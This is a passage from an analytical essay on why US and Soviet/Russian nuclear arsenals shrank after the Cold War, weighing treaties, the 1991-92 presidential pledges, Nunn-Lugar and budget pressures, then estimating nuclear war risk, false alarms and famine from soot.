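The Soviet Union broke up five months after Gorbachev signed START I, leaving strategic weapons in four new countries, and the treaty did not enter into force until December 1994. The 1997 edition of Norris and Cochran's yearly tables shows Soviet strategic warheads peaking at 11,540 in 1989. Russia and the other successor states had about 8,000 at the end of 1994 and 7,250 two years later. More than 80 percent of the decline up to 1996 therefore came before the treaty was legally binding. Some of that was probably early compliance, since both governments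 expected the treaty to take effect, and some had other causes, which the next section covers. Both sides completed the required cuts by December 2001.

### START II and the Moscow Treaty

START II would have dealt with multiple warheads more directly. Presidents Bush and Yeltsin agreed in January 1993 to reduce to 3,000 to 3,500 warheads each and to ban land-based missiles carrying more than one. These missiles are tempting targets because an attacker who uses two warheads against a silo may destroy ten.

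The US Senate approved START II in 1996. The Russian parliament followed in 2000 but tied its approval to the survival of the ABM Treaty and to amendments that the Senate never voted on, so START II never took effect. When the United States left the ABM Treaty in June 2002, Russia declared itself free of START II and prepared to keep its SS-18s until about 2015 instead of retiring them by 2008, according to *Strategic Arms Control (START)*, a research guide from BITS, a security institute in Berlin.

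The Moscow Treaty of May 2002 best supports the view that treaties only record existing plans. It required each side to have between 1,700 and 2,200 operationally deployed strategic warheads by 31 December 2012, the day the treaty was due to expire. It had no agreed counting rules or inspections, and each side could store the warheads it removed. President George W. Bush had announced the same range as a unilateral American plan six months earlier and at first saw no need for a treaty. Many experts already expected Russia to fall to between 1,000 and 1,500 warheads by 2010 for lack of money. The United States reported 1,968 deployed warheads in December 2009, three years ahead of schedule, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Strategic Nuclear Forces* (2019).

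### A year under New START

New START, signed in April 2010, gave both sides until February 2018 to reach its ceilings of 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. A third ceiling of 800 covered launchers and bombers, whether or not they were deployed. New START counted the warheads on each missile instead of assigning a fixed number to each missile type, but it counted each bomber as one warhead.

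Under New START, each side could make 18 inspections a year, up to ten at bases with deployed weapons and the other eight for weapons that were not deployed. At the bases with deployed weapons, the host gave the inspectors a list of how many warheads each missile carried. The inspectors picked one missile and counted its warheads, as the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* describes. The host could cover the warheads to hide their design, as long as the inspectors could still count them.

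Inspectors checked only one missile per visit, but the host did not know which one they would choose. If a government secretly put extra warheads on a tenth of its missiles, ten random checks a year would have about a 65 percent chance of finding at least one of those missiles within a year, and almost an 88 percent chance within two.

Twice a year the two governments exchanged full data on their forces. Between exchanges they notified each other when launchers moved or changed status. They had sent 19,852 of these notifications by the spring of 2020, or about six a day, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *A Decade After Signing, New START Treaty Is Working* (2020). They had also made 328 inspections. The maximum for nine full years was 324, and four more took place in 2020 before the pandemic stopped them, so both sides appear to have used every inspection available.

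In March 2020 the United States had 655 deployed missiles and bombers with 1,373 warheads, and Russia had 485 with 1,326. Together the two countries had removed 638 warheads from deployment since 2011, less than 8 percent of their combined military stockpiles. Inspections never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023 but said it would keep to the treaty's limits, according to the U.S. State Department's *2024 New START Treaty Implementation Report* (2025).

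### Planned cuts and planned growth

In 1990 Norris and Cochran called the coming START I treaty "arms control without pain or sacrifice". They had a good case on the American side. The 450 Minuteman II missiles dated from the late 1960s and would reach the end of a 30-year life by 1998. The Navy already planned to retire its 23 remaining older missile submarines between 1994 and 1999, and the Pentagon had told Congress it would have to do so with or without a treaty. The treaty also allowed every new American weapon then in development.

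The claim that all the retirements would have happened anyway goes too far, and some figures from the same source count against it. The Soviet Union had to give up half of its SS-18s, which it had been upgrading until very recently. The United States would have to withdraw some of its submarine missiles 10 to 15 years early. The US Air Force had planned to deploy about 3,000 long-range cruise missiles, but under the new rules its bombers had room for at most 1,900, partly because the bomber force was shrinking.

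Critics of New START similarly argued that Russia would probably reduce its forces without a treaty, as the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2019) reports. Russia's starting numbers support their argument. Adding its later cuts back to its 2020 figures gives 521 deployed missiles and bombers and 1,537 warheads in February 2011, so Russia was already under both ceilings on deployed forces when the treaty took effect. The United States had 882 deployed missiles and bombers and 1,800 warheads. The treaty required Russia to cut only its total number of launchers and bombers, deployed or not, from 875 to the ceiling of 800.

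Russia's later reductions, however, suggest that the treaty did constrain it. As Russia replaced old missiles with new ones that carried more warheads, its deployed total rose to almost 1,800 warheads in 2016, according to the data it supplied under the treaty. By the deadline in February 2018, the total had fallen to 1,444. Russia may have had technical reasons for some of this, since totals fluctuate as missiles go in and out of maintenance. But a drop of about 350 warheads just before a legal deadline is hard to explain without the treaty.

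A treaty that only records what both sides already plan to do can still be useful, because each side learns what the other intends. Norris and Cochran grant that the SALT agreements made forces more predictable, even as the two sides added over 13,000 strategic warheads after 1972. General John Hyten, who headed US Strategic Command, valued New START for similar reasons. He knew from its ceilings roughly how large Russia's strategic force would be in the coming years, and its inspections gave him a view of weapons that satellites could not.

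## Why the arsenals shrank after the Cold War

Between 1986 and January 2026, the number of nuclear warheads in the world fell by about 58,000. Roughly two-thirds were Soviet or Russian, and nearly all the rest were American. Treaties alone cannot explain the decline, because they did not require anyone to destroy warheads. Washington and Moscow also announced and made large cuts outside the treaties. The arsenals shrank further because the Soviet Union collapsed, Russia ran short of money, and commanders on both sides lost interest in many of their older weapons.

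### The American stockpile and the treaties

According to the Department of Energy's yearly counts, the US stockpile fell by nearly a third between its 1967 peak and 1990, to 21,392 warheads, though no treaty required this. Warheads also became less powerful. The average American weapon once had a yield of more than a megaton, but by 1997 it was just above 200 kilotons, according to the National Academies' *The Future of U.S. Nuclear Weapons Policy* (1997). This is probably because missiles became more accurate, and a missile that lands closer to its target can destroy it with a smaller explosion. But by the 1980s obsolescence was no longer shrinking the stockpile, which stood at 22,886 warheads in 1982 and 23,205 in 1988.

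The stockpile then fell by almost half in four years, to 10,979 warheads in September 1994, three months before START I took effect. It fell by only about 450 more over the seven years in which START I required reductions, because the Pentagon could take warheads off missiles and store them.

Treaty politics may even have slowed the cuts. The Congressional Research Service reports that, starting with the 1998 budget, Congress barred the Pentagon from spending money to retire weapons below START I levels, hoping to push the Russian parliament to approve START II. Congress repealed the ban in the 2002 budget. Between 2002 and 2009 the US stockpile again fell by about half, from 10,457 warheads to 5,113. The only new US-Russian arms control treaty to take effect in those years, the Moscow Treaty, did not limit stored warheads.

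The timing is evidence against treaties as the direct cause of the reductions, but governments sometimes begin cutting before a treaty takes effect. Presidents Bush and Gorbachev signed START I in July 1991, and the steepest part of the decline came within the next 14 months.

### The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives

In August 1991 Soviet hardliners tried to overthrow Gorbachev. The coup collapsed within three days, but while it lasted American officials did not know who controlled the Soviet nuclear arsenal. They worried most about tactical weapons, which were small, easy to move and scattered across hundreds of sites, some in republics that were about to become independent. A treaty would have taken too long, so Bush asked his staff for something quicker, and they put together a package of measures in about three weeks (*When the Nuke Plan Changed*, Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2011).

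Bush announced the package on television on 27 September and said the United States would go ahead whatever the Soviet Union did. Gorbachev answered eight days later. On 28 January 1992 Bush cancelled several strategic programmes and capped the B-2 bomber at 20 aircraft, and Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, responded the next day. These announcements became known as the Presidential Nuclear Initiatives.

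| Weapons | Bush, September 1991 | Gorbachev, October 1991 | Yeltsin, January 1992 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artillery shells and short-range missile warheads | Destroy all | Destroy all, and all nuclear mines | Same |
| Tactical weapons at sea | Remove from ships and attack submarines, destroy many | Remove from ships and submarines, destroy some | Destroy a third |
| Air defence warheads | – | Store, destroy a "portion" | Destroy half |
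| Tactical weapons for the air force | Keep | Store, if the US does too | Destroy half |
| Strategic weapons | Take bombers and 450 missiles off alert | Take bombers and 503 missiles off alert, go 1,000 warheads below START I's ceiling | Meet START I's ceiling four years early |

*The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991-1992* (Koch, 2018) describes how an American delegation landed in Moscow at midday on 5 October to press for a positive response. Soviet officials handed the delegation's leader a copy of the speech Gorbachev would give that evening, which went further than even the most optimistic American official would have predicted. Gorbachev gave up little with some of his pledges, because Soviet bombers were not routinely on alert and the Soviet Union probably could not have afforded to keep the 6,000 warheads START I allowed.

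By mid-1992 the United States had removed all its ground-launched nuclear weapons from Europe and its tactical nuclear weapons from its ships. It destroyed about 1,700 artillery shells and missile warheads brought back from Europe, another 400 from its own territory, and about half of its naval tactical weapons.

Corin's *Presidential Nuclear Initiatives* estimates that the two sides withdrew perhaps 17,000 tactical weapons, but this figure is very uncertain. The paper cites estimates by the researcher Joshua Handler that the American tactical arsenal fell from 7,165 warheads in 1991 to 1,670 in 2001, while the Soviet and then Russian arsenal fell from somewhere between 15,000 and 21,700 to 3,590. The combined drop is therefore between 16,900 and 23,600. But the Arms Control Association's *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives (PNIs) on Tactical Nuclear Weapons at a Glance* reports that some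 estimates of the 1991 Soviet arsenal are as low as 12,000, which would make the combined drop about 13,900.

### Why Bush took the risk

Fuhrmann and Early (2008), in *Following START*, tested five theories of foreign policy against Bush's decision to act without a treaty. They concluded that the best explanation is prospect theory, a psychological theory that people take bigger risks to avoid a loss than to secure a gain. After the coup, Bush had to consider that Soviet warheads might go missing, which would have made waiting for a treaty look worse than acting without one. Fuhrmann and Early think the United States took significant risks, and that nobody can fully explain the initiatives without looking at Bush himself.

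Koch's account makes the gamble look smaller. Several American commanders believed that modern conventional weapons could do many of the jobs they had once given to nuclear ones. NATO allies were resisting new ground-launched nuclear weapons. Earlier that September, the Senate had voted against funding three of the programmes Bush then cancelled.

But obsolescence alone had not been enough. General Colin Powell, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, had already tried to get rid of nuclear artillery, which his staff considered expensive, trouble-prone and largely outdated, but the Army and Defense Secretary Dick Cheney opposed him. The shells had been just as outdated before the coup, so the coup itself probably overcame the opposition.

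The Soviets had also been moving in this direction. The National Security Archive (2016), which published the declassified record, notes that Bush was taking up proposals Gorbachev had made years earlier. Corin, citing the analyst Nikolai Sokov, reports that by early 1991 the Soviet military had already withdrawn tactical weapons from every republic outside Russia except Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus. In 1999 Alexei Arbatov, a member of the Russian parliament, said Russia would have declared the weapons covered by the pledges obsolete and dismantled them anyway.

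### Doubts about Russian completion

The pledges were not legally binding or subject to inspection, and the main record of what each side had promised was the speeches. In November 1991 the CIA estimated that Gorbachev's measures would destroy or put into central storage almost 75 percent of Soviet tactical warheads, but doubted that he could carry them out in full. The two governments exchanged detailed progress reports at first, but the Russian reports became less and less informative, and then the exchange stopped.

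In 2007 a Russian general said that the army had given up all its tactical weapons, and that the air force had cut its own by 50 percent, missile defence by 60 percent and the nuclear submarines by 30 percent. These cuts were close to what Yeltsin had promised, but outsiders had no way to check them. Even the American figures are not fully consistent. The United States had promised to eliminate its entire stock of Lance missile warheads, supposedly 850, but by 1997 it had dismantled 1,170.

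The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) estimates that Russia still has 767 naval tactical warheads and 488 for land-based aircraft. Russia promised to destroy only part of these stocks, so keeping some does not break the pledges. But Koch notes that several Russian officials have denied that the pledges still bind Russia. Russia has also been moving tactical weapons into Belarus, according to the Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2026). The last Soviet tactical weapons had left Belarus in 1992.

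The former American officials Koch interviewed still considered the initiatives a success. They were judging their own work, but they reasonably argued that the United States was willing to make its cuts regardless, so even incomplete Russian cuts were better than nothing.

### Nunn-Lugar and the warheads outside Russia

In December 1991 Cheney said on television that if the Soviets kept control of 99 percent of their warheads, as many as 250 could still go astray. Three days earlier Bush had signed a law, sponsored by Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, to help pay for securing and dismantling Soviet weapons. The resulting Cooperative Threat Reduction programme had $400 million in its first year. Congress had allocated $1.6 billion by November 1997, according to *DoD Helps Create Nuclear-Free Nations* (1997). The programme later expanded to cover chemical and biological dangers, and the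 Obama administration requested $519 million for it for fiscal 2013.

By May 2013 the programme had deactivated 7,616 warheads and destroyed 926 long-range land-based missiles, 498 silos, 155 bombers and 33 submarines, according to the Defense Threat Reduction Agency's *Nunn–Lugar CTR Scorecard* (2013). A deactivated warhead has been removed from its missile or bomber but not necessarily dismantled.

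The programme's clearest success was outside Russia. A CIA list put 3,429 strategic warheads in other republics in 1991 (National Security Archive, *3429 Soviet Nuclear Warheads Outside Russia at End of USSR in 1991*, 2016). The Soviet collapse left Ukraine with more nuclear weapons on its territory than Britain, France or China. Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus sent their tactical weapons to Russia by mid-1992, but the strategic ones took longer because Ukraine wanted security guarantees and compensation. In January 1992 Yeltsin told the US Secretary of State that Russia was considering disabling the missiles in all three countries by swapping a small part during routine maintenance.

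START I helped because it entered into force only after the three countries had agreed to give up their warheads and joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In December 1994 Russia, the United States and Britain also promised to respect Ukraine's borders, a promise Russia broke in 2014. Kazakhstan was free of nuclear weapons by April 1995, Ukraine by June 1996 and Belarus by November 1996. The $1.6 billion comes to about $470,000 for each of these 3,429 warheads, but much of the money went to Russia and to other work, so less than that was spent on removing each one.

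Ukraine might not have been able to keep its warheads for long. In 1994 Vitaly Kataev, a Russian missile specialist, wrote that they had a permitted life of 12 years and that Ukraine would soon be asking Russia to take them and paying it to do so. He was advising the Russian side in a dispute over compensation, so he may have overstated the problem. Moving the warheads to Russia mainly prevented three more countries from having nuclear weapons, and did not reduce the world total.

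No Soviet warhead is known to have gone missing, and the National Security Archive gives Nunn-Lugar much of the credit. But the CIA judged in 1991 that Soviet controls were generally adequate except in a major crisis such as civil war, so the warheads might have stayed secure without American money.

### The uranium purchase

Thomas Neff, an American physicist, suggested in 1991 that the United States buy the uranium from Russian warheads and use it in power stations. The two governments signed an agreement in 1993. Between 1995 and 2013 Russia shipped reactor fuel made by diluting 500 tonnes of highly enriched uranium, and both sides monitored the work, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Last HEU-LEU program shipment to leave Russia* (2013). Officials usually describe this as 20,000 warheads, which is a conversion at 25 kilograms of uranium per warhead rather than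 a count of weapons.

The United States spent $17 billion on the purchases, according to Fox News' *US, Russia complete 'Megatons to Megawatts' program aimed at eliminating uranium* (2015). That is about $850,000 for each of the 20,000 warheads. The net cost was much lower because the United States got reactor fuel in return. It also sent Russia a similar quantity of natural uranium, which some totals may include and others may not.

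The purchase probably had little effect on how many warheads Russia kept in service, since Russia was already retiring them in large numbers. But it made the cuts harder to reverse, because Russia would have to enrich the uranium again to use it in weapons. It also brought income to a nuclear industry that badly needed it. In July 1993 Russia's atomic energy minister had told Yeltsin that staff at its two weapons design centres had not received that month's pay.

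### Dividing up the fall

One way to divide the 58,000 warheads among the causes is to estimate the most each could explain and the number it explains even on a sceptical view.

Treaties could explain at most 30 percent of the total fall in warheads, and only if they account for the whole fall in American and Soviet strategic warheads. By Norris and Cochran's count, the two countries had 23,797 strategic warheads in 1989. Russia now has about 2,600 and the United States has at most 3,700, a fall of about 17,500. A sceptic would credit treaties only with cuts that neither side seems to have planned. These are the 2,692 missiles destroyed under the INF Treaty, the 1,540 warheads on half of the Soviet SS-18s, and the roughly 350 warheads Russia removed before New START's deadline. Even counting one warhead for each INF missile, these cuts come to about 8 percent of the total fall, or less if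 some of the warheads stayed in storage.

The pledges could explain a cut of up to 23,600 tactical warheads, or 40 percent of the fall. If Arbatov was right about the Russian weapons, the pledges explain at most the American cut of about 5,500 warheads, some of which the United States would have retired anyway.

Even on the most generous counts, treaties and pledges leave about 30 percent of the fall unexplained. Most of that was probably due to ageing, obsolescence and lack of money, which are hard to separate. Koch thinks economic trouble was probably the main reason for Yeltsin's strategic cuts. But lack of money also slowed the dismantling, since Russia may have been able to take apart only a few hundred warheads a year.

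To estimate the effect of political change, we can ask how much the arsenals would have shrunk if the Cold War had continued and both sides had still carried out the INF Treaty and START I. The Los Angeles Times (1992) reported that START I would leave each side with about 8,500 weapons. By that figure, the two treaties together would have produced about 16 percent of the actual fall. Ordinary retirements would have added to the reduction, though the American stockpile barely changed between 1982 and 1988.

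| Cause | Rough share of the fall since 1986 | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Treaties | 5–30% | What each side would have retired anyway |
| Pledges of 1991 and 1992 | 5–40% | Size of the Soviet tactical arsenal, and Soviet plans for it |
| Obsolescence and lack of money, with no treaty or pledge | 30–90% | Soviet and Russian plans, which are mostly secret |
| End of the Cold War and of the Soviet Union | 60–85% | How far arsenals would have shrunk if the rivalry had continued |

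The last row overlaps with the others, because political change acted largely through treaties, pledges and budgets.

Supporters of treaties can argue that these figures understate how much treaties mattered, because START I made the pledges safe to offer. Bush and Gorbachev had signed it eight weeks before Bush's speech. Bush took 450 missiles off alert that the United States was going to eliminate under START I, and Gorbachev measured his extra cut against the treaty's ceiling. Once the two sides had agreed to cap and inspect their long-range weapons, they could give up short-range ones without worrying much about deterrence.

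However, START I was not yet in force in 1991, and its inspections had not begun. The negotiations had started in 1982 and finished only after the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet Union's military alliance in Eastern Europe, had dissolved. Political change seems more likely to have produced both the treaty and the pledges. The later American record supports this, since the stockpile hardly changed while START I's cuts were under way and then halved when no treaty required it.

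Treaties can more plausibly be credited with making the cuts verifiable than with causing them. Inspectors and data exchanges let both governments confirm that START I's reductions were complete in 2001. Gorbachev promised in a speech to destroy warheads, with no provision for inspection, and thirty-five years later nobody outside Russia knows how many of them still exist.

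## Whether smaller arsenals made nuclear war less likely or only less deadly

How much safer the cuts made the world depends on how much they lowered the probability of nuclear war and the number of people it would kill. The probability is harder to estimate.

### Estimating the probability

The simplest way to estimate the risk of nuclear war is to count the years without one. There have been 81 since August 1945, which is too few to distinguish well between low rates of risk. If the chance of nuclear war were 1 percent a year, the chance of getting through 81 years without one would be 0.99 to the power of 81, or about 44 percent. At 0.5 percent a year, it would be about 67 percent. The record therefore favours the lower rate by only 1.5 to 1, so someone who began by thinking the two rates equally likely should now give the lower one a probability of 60 percent. The record is stronger evidence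 against high rates, since at 5 percent a year the chance of no nuclear war in 81 years would be under 2 percent.

Counting the years without nuclear war is even less useful for judging whether the cuts helped. Suppose the risk of nuclear war was 1 percent a year until the arsenals peaked in 1986. The chance of avoiding one for the next 40 years was then about 67 percent if the annual risk stayed the same, and about 82 percent if it halved. So avoiding nuclear war for those 40 years was only about 1.2 times as likely if the risk halved as if it stayed the same.

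*A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) gives further reasons to distrust the historical rate. The only nuclear war so far took place when one country had the bomb and nobody could retaliate. The danger also varies from year to year with political circumstances. And a large enough war might have left few people alive to study the historical record, so anyone who can study it is bound to find it reassuring.

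An alternative is to break a war down into steps and estimate each one. Hellman (2012), in *Nuclear Weapons, Risk and Hope*, did this for a crisis over Cuba like the one in 1962:

annual rate of war = R × P1 × P2 × P3

R is the yearly rate of events that could start such a crisis. Hellman found three in 50 years, or 0.06 a year. P1 is the chance that such an event becomes a crisis, which he put at one in three. P2 is the chance that someone then uses a nuclear weapon, and P3 is the chance that this grows into full-scale war. There are no historical figures for P2 or P3, so he tried values from 10 to 50 percent for each. The result is a risk of between 0.02 and 0.5 percent a year, and the 25-fold range comes entirely from those last two guesses. Hellman calls this estimate a lower bound because it leaves out every other way a war could start.

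Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, studied one of those other ways, in which the United States or Russia mistakes a false alarm for an attack and launches what it believes is a counterattack. They used a fault tree, a diagram engineers use to trace how small failures could combine to cause an accident. In the American system, a warning from one type of sensor brings operators together to investigate. If a second type of sensor confirms the warning, they hold a threat assessment conference, and if that conference has high confidence in the warning, the president has to decide whether to launch. Between 1977 and 1983, the first stage happened between 43 and 255 times a year, and the second happened either twice a year or not at all. No American alarm is known to have reached the third stage.

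The weakest part of the calculation is the chance that a leader would launch. Barrett and colleagues knew of only one alarm, in Russia in 1995, that had led a leader to consider immediate retaliation, and he did not launch. Their method first treats every probability from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely, then adjusts for the known cases. With one case and no launch, it gives an average chance of one in three, which comes mostly from the starting assumption.

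Barrett and colleagues' median estimate is 0.9 percent a year, with a 90 percent range from 0.02 to 7 percent. If leaders would never believe an alarm in calm times, the median falls to 0.3 percent. The top of the range is hard to believe as a long-run rate, since at 7 percent a year the chance of 81 years without nuclear war would be about 0.3 percent. The researchers think some of their inputs are too high, but they also left out many ways the system could fail.

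Other analysts ask experts. *Time to nuclear Armageddon*, an online compilation, lists annual probabilities of 0.3 percent from the Project for the Study of the 21st Century, which polled security specialists in 2015, and 0.7 percent from the Good Judgment Project, which pools many people's forecasts. Experts also disagree about how close past incidents came to nuclear war. Some historians think many came very close and others think none did, so Baum and colleagues, who compiled 60 incidents that might have led to nuclear war, did not try to rate them.

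In *Reflections*, Scouras concludes that no single method of estimating the risk of nuclear war is good enough and that analysts have to combine them. Hellman argues that such estimates are still worth making because similar analysis has exposed unforeseen weaknesses in nuclear reactors and space systems. That seems right. The estimates are too imprecise to show whether the danger halved, but the models show which conditions it depends on.

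Neither Hellman's formula nor the fault tree includes the number of warheads. Public US government estimates of the risk also did not rise with the number of warheads. They started at 10 percent a year early in the Cold War, ranged from 0.5 to 2 percent in the 1960s and 1970s, and fell to 0.1 percent in the 1980s, when the world's arsenals were at their largest.

### How cuts could change the odds

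The most direct benefit of a smaller arsenal is having fewer weapons to lose, steal or set off by accident. In 1961 an American bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two hydrogen bombs. According to a declassified report quoted in Rethink Priorities' *How likely is a nuclear exchange between the US and Russia*, a single low-voltage switch prevented a catastrophe. An accidental explosion could lead to war if a government mistook it for an attack during a tense period.

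The Goldsboro accident happened because the US Air Force kept armed bombers in the air. It stopped doing so routinely in 1968, when the American stockpile was still close to its peak. This change probably prevented more accidents than a moderate cut in warheads would have. Mistakes also continued after the stockpile shrank. In 2007 an American bomber mistakenly flew six nuclear-armed cruise missiles across the country, and in 2010 controllers lost contact with 50 land-based missiles for 45 minutes.

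Theft matters too, though less for this kind of war. In the fault tree, terrorist use of a nuclear weapon causes fewer than a tenth as many serious false alarms as ordinary malfunctions. The case that cuts made theft and misuse less likely is strongest for the withdrawal of thousands of scattered tactical weapons after 1991.

Cuts could also reduce what a government gains by striking first. Suppose two rivals each have 100 missiles in silos, with ten warheads on each missile, and two warheads aimed at a silo destroy it 90 percent of the time. An attacker could fire 20 missiles, destroy about 90 of the other side's, and have 800 warheads left against 100. Now suppose each side keeps its 1,000 warheads but puts each one on its own missile. Striking first would then be a terrible idea, because an attacker who fired all 1,000 missiles would destroy only about 450 and have no warheads left against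 the other side's 550.

This is why negotiators cared so much about missiles with multiple warheads, and why cutting single-warhead missiles first could make a crisis more dangerous. Kristensen and Korda consider the spread of multiple-warhead missiles one of the two most destabilizing current developments. The other is the growing overlap between nuclear and conventional forces, especially missiles that can carry either kind of warhead, since an opponent may not know which kind is coming. In practice, submarines have limited the gain from striking first.

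The INF Treaty may also have lowered the odds of nuclear war by giving Soviet leaders more time to decide. American Pershing II missiles in West Germany could have reached targets in the western Soviet Union in about ten minutes, while a missile from the United States takes about half an hour. Eliminating the Pershings removed one source of very short warning, but the treaty did not limit submarines, which can fire from close to an enemy's coast. For that kind of attack, Barrett and colleagues put the time left to decide at effectively zero.

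### The case against very small forces

Some strategists argue that deep cuts would make war more likely. A small force is easier to destroy completely, which could tempt an enemy to attack in a crisis and pressure the owner to launch before its missiles are lost. If an attacker has a 95 percent chance of destroying each missile, it has about a 36 percent chance of destroying all 20 missiles in a small force. With 200 missiles, that chance falls to about 1 in 30,000, and around ten would probably survive.

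This is a serious objection to cutting to a few dozen weapons at known sites. It is much weaker against cuts to mobile or sea-based forces, and it hardly applies to the cuts of the past 40 years, because the United States and Russia still have almost 1,800 deployed warheads each.

The political scientist Kenneth Waltz argued that deterrence makes the probability of nuclear war close to zero. If he is right, cuts can do little to reduce the risk and might weaken the threat that keeps the peace. Scott Sagan answered that accidents, false alarms and unintended escalation can start a war that neither side wants, and the false alarms that have occurred are the best evidence for his view.

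### The false alarms

In November 1979, screens at NORAD, the North American air defence command, showed a large Soviet attack because a training tape was running on the live system. In June 1980, a faulty computer chip produced more warnings of incoming missiles. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite signalled the launch of five American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged that it was a malfunction. In January 1995, Russian operators detected a scientific rocket launched from Norway that resembled a Trident missile fired from an American submarine, and President Yeltsin had to consider whether to retaliate.

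Barrett and colleagues rank the 1983 alarm as equivalent to an American threat assessment conference that went no further, and the 1995 alarm one stage higher. By this ranking, the most serious of these alarms came after the Cold War had ended, the Pershing missiles were gone, and the American stockpile had fallen by more than half. American equipment had also raised a false alarm in 1960, when the Soviet Union had relatively few warheads. It reported a missile attack with 99.9 percent certainty, and officers eventually worked out that the radar had detected the rising moon.

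A handful of incidents can't establish a trend, and NORAD has published no false alarm rates since the mid-1980s. But fewer warheads probably wouldn't have prevented any of these errors. In one case a large arsenal may even have helped. Petrov later said he expected a real American attack to involve far more than five missiles. If the United States had owned only a few dozen, an attack with five might have seemed more believable to him.

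Alert procedures affected the likelihood of war more than the size of arsenals did. False alarms didn't lead to war because officers had time to compare one source of information with another and didn't already expect an attack. In a crisis, NORAD could treat a warning from one type of sensor as sufficient, and could even count an unexplained sensor failure as a sign of attack. Barrett and colleagues assume that US-Russian crises are rare and last 13 to 30 days, so they average about half a day per year. Yet crises account for roughly half of the risk in their main calculation.

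They also tested two changes that would not remove any warheads. If both countries kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, and each believed the other was doing so, the median annual risk would fall from 0.9 to 0.3 percent. If both instead lowered their alert level half the time, without the other knowing when, it would fall to 0.5 percent. Halving the arsenals would not change the risk in the model, partly because the model leaves out some ways the number of warheads could affect the risk.

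Common Dreams (2015) reported a joint call by American and Russian generals to give up launch on warning, the practice of firing before an apparent attack arrives. Critics usually object that a crisis would set off a race to put missiles back on alert, and that neither side could easily check what the other was doing. The generals replied that both countries have forces designed to survive a first strike, so neither would need to race. NTI, an American organisation that works on nuclear threats, also wants US and Russian weapons taken off prompt launch, and points out that nobody can recall a missile after launch.

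Baum and colleagues say that high alert probably makes a deliberate attack less likely and an accidental launch more likely, so the right level of alert depends on which danger is greater. For two countries with many missiles at sea, accidental launch looks like the greater danger.

Neither government has made the change. In *False Alarms, True Dangers?*, Barrett warns against treating a US-Russian nuclear war as a remote threat merely because the arsenals have shrunk and neither country is actively threatening the other. Nuclear war probably did become less likely after the Cold War, mainly because there were fewer crises in which a leader might have believed a false alarm. New crises can reverse that decline much faster than a country can enlarge its arsenal.

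### Direct deaths and famine

Smaller arsenals have a clearer effect on how many people a war would kill than on how likely war is, but the effect on deaths depends heavily on smoke. Burning cities produce soot, which absorbs sunlight, heats the air around it and rises. If it gets above the weather, rain can't wash it out, and it can block sunlight for years. In one simulation described by Eos, sunlight reaching the ground fell by about 75 percent, rainfall by 58 percent, and temperatures were almost 10°C below normal after two or three years.

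Xia and colleagues (2022) combined climate, crop and fishery models to estimate how many people would starve after each of six possible nuclear wars. Five are between India and Pakistan, and the sixth involves attacks on the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France, Germany and Japan.

| Weapons used | Yield of each (kilotons) | Soot (million tonnes) | Direct deaths (millions) | People without food after two years (millions) | People without food per weapon (millions) |
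|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 15 | 5 | 27 | 255 | 2.6 |
| 250 | 15 | 16 | 52 | 926 | 3.7 |
| 250 | 50 | 27 | 97 | 1,426 | 5.7 |
| 250 | 100 | 37 | 127 | 2,081 | 8.3 |
| 500 | 100 | 47 | 164 | 2,512 | 5.0 |
| 4,400 | 100 | 150 | 360 | 5,341 | 1.2 |

In every case the famine kills many more people than the explosions, and most of the victims could be in countries that took no part in the war. Calories from major crops fall by 7 percent over the first five years with 5 million tonnes of soot, and by about 90 percent in the third and fourth years with 150 million tonnes.

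The famine figures depend on what people do as well as on the climate. Xia and colleagues assume that all international food trade stops and that farmers still feed half of the usual livestock grain to animals. If countries instead shared food equally, wasted none at home and fed all the livestock grain to people, there would be enough for everyone even with 47 million tonnes of soot. That degree of cooperation is hard to imagine after a nuclear war, but the 2.5 billion deaths in the 47-million-tonne scenario would be partly due to how food was distributed.

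### The dispute over soot

Scientists at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, doubt that the soot would get high enough. In *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange*, Reisner and colleagues (2018) simulated 100 Hiroshima-sized explosions in India and Pakistan. The simulated fires produced about 3.7 million tonnes of soot, not much less than the 5 million in earlier work, but most of it stayed below about 12 kilometres and rain soon removed it. The effect on global temperature was small and lasted no more than five years.

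When Reisner and colleagues instead put 5 million tonnes of soot directly into the upper troposphere, at 9 to 13 kilometres, they got cooling similar to that in the earlier studies. So the two camps largely agree about how the climate would respond to soot, but disagree about how cities burn.

*The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan* (Hess, 2020) describes the debate over the simulation by Reisner's team. Alan Robock and other critics objected that it modelled a suburb of Atlanta, with less than a tenth of the fuel per square metre of any Indian or Pakistani urban area in the earlier studies. That was too little to start a firestorm, in which many fires merge into a single column, as they did at Hiroshima. The simulation also covered only 40 minutes of burning, in dry air, although the Hiroshima fires lasted for hours and moisture condensing in a smoke plume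 can carry it higher.

Reisner's team reran their fire simulation with 72 times as much fuel. Soot rose only about sixfold, because the fires ran short of oxygen. They also said their original figure was 10 to 100 times too high, because they had assumed all the burnt carbon became soot. They argued that modern concrete buildings would collapse into rubble that smoulders instead of feeding a firestorm.

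The sixfold increase would mean about 22 million tonnes of soot, over four times the amount in the earlier studies. The team's own correction would reduce that to between 0.2 and 2 million tonnes. The estimate therefore depends heavily on how much of a burning city turns into soot, which nobody has measured well. Smoke from recent forest fires in Canada and Australia rose into the stratosphere, which supports Robock's position on how high the smoke would rise. But those fires sent up at most 20,000 tonnes of soot, 1/250 of the amount in the smallest war Xia and colleagues modelled.

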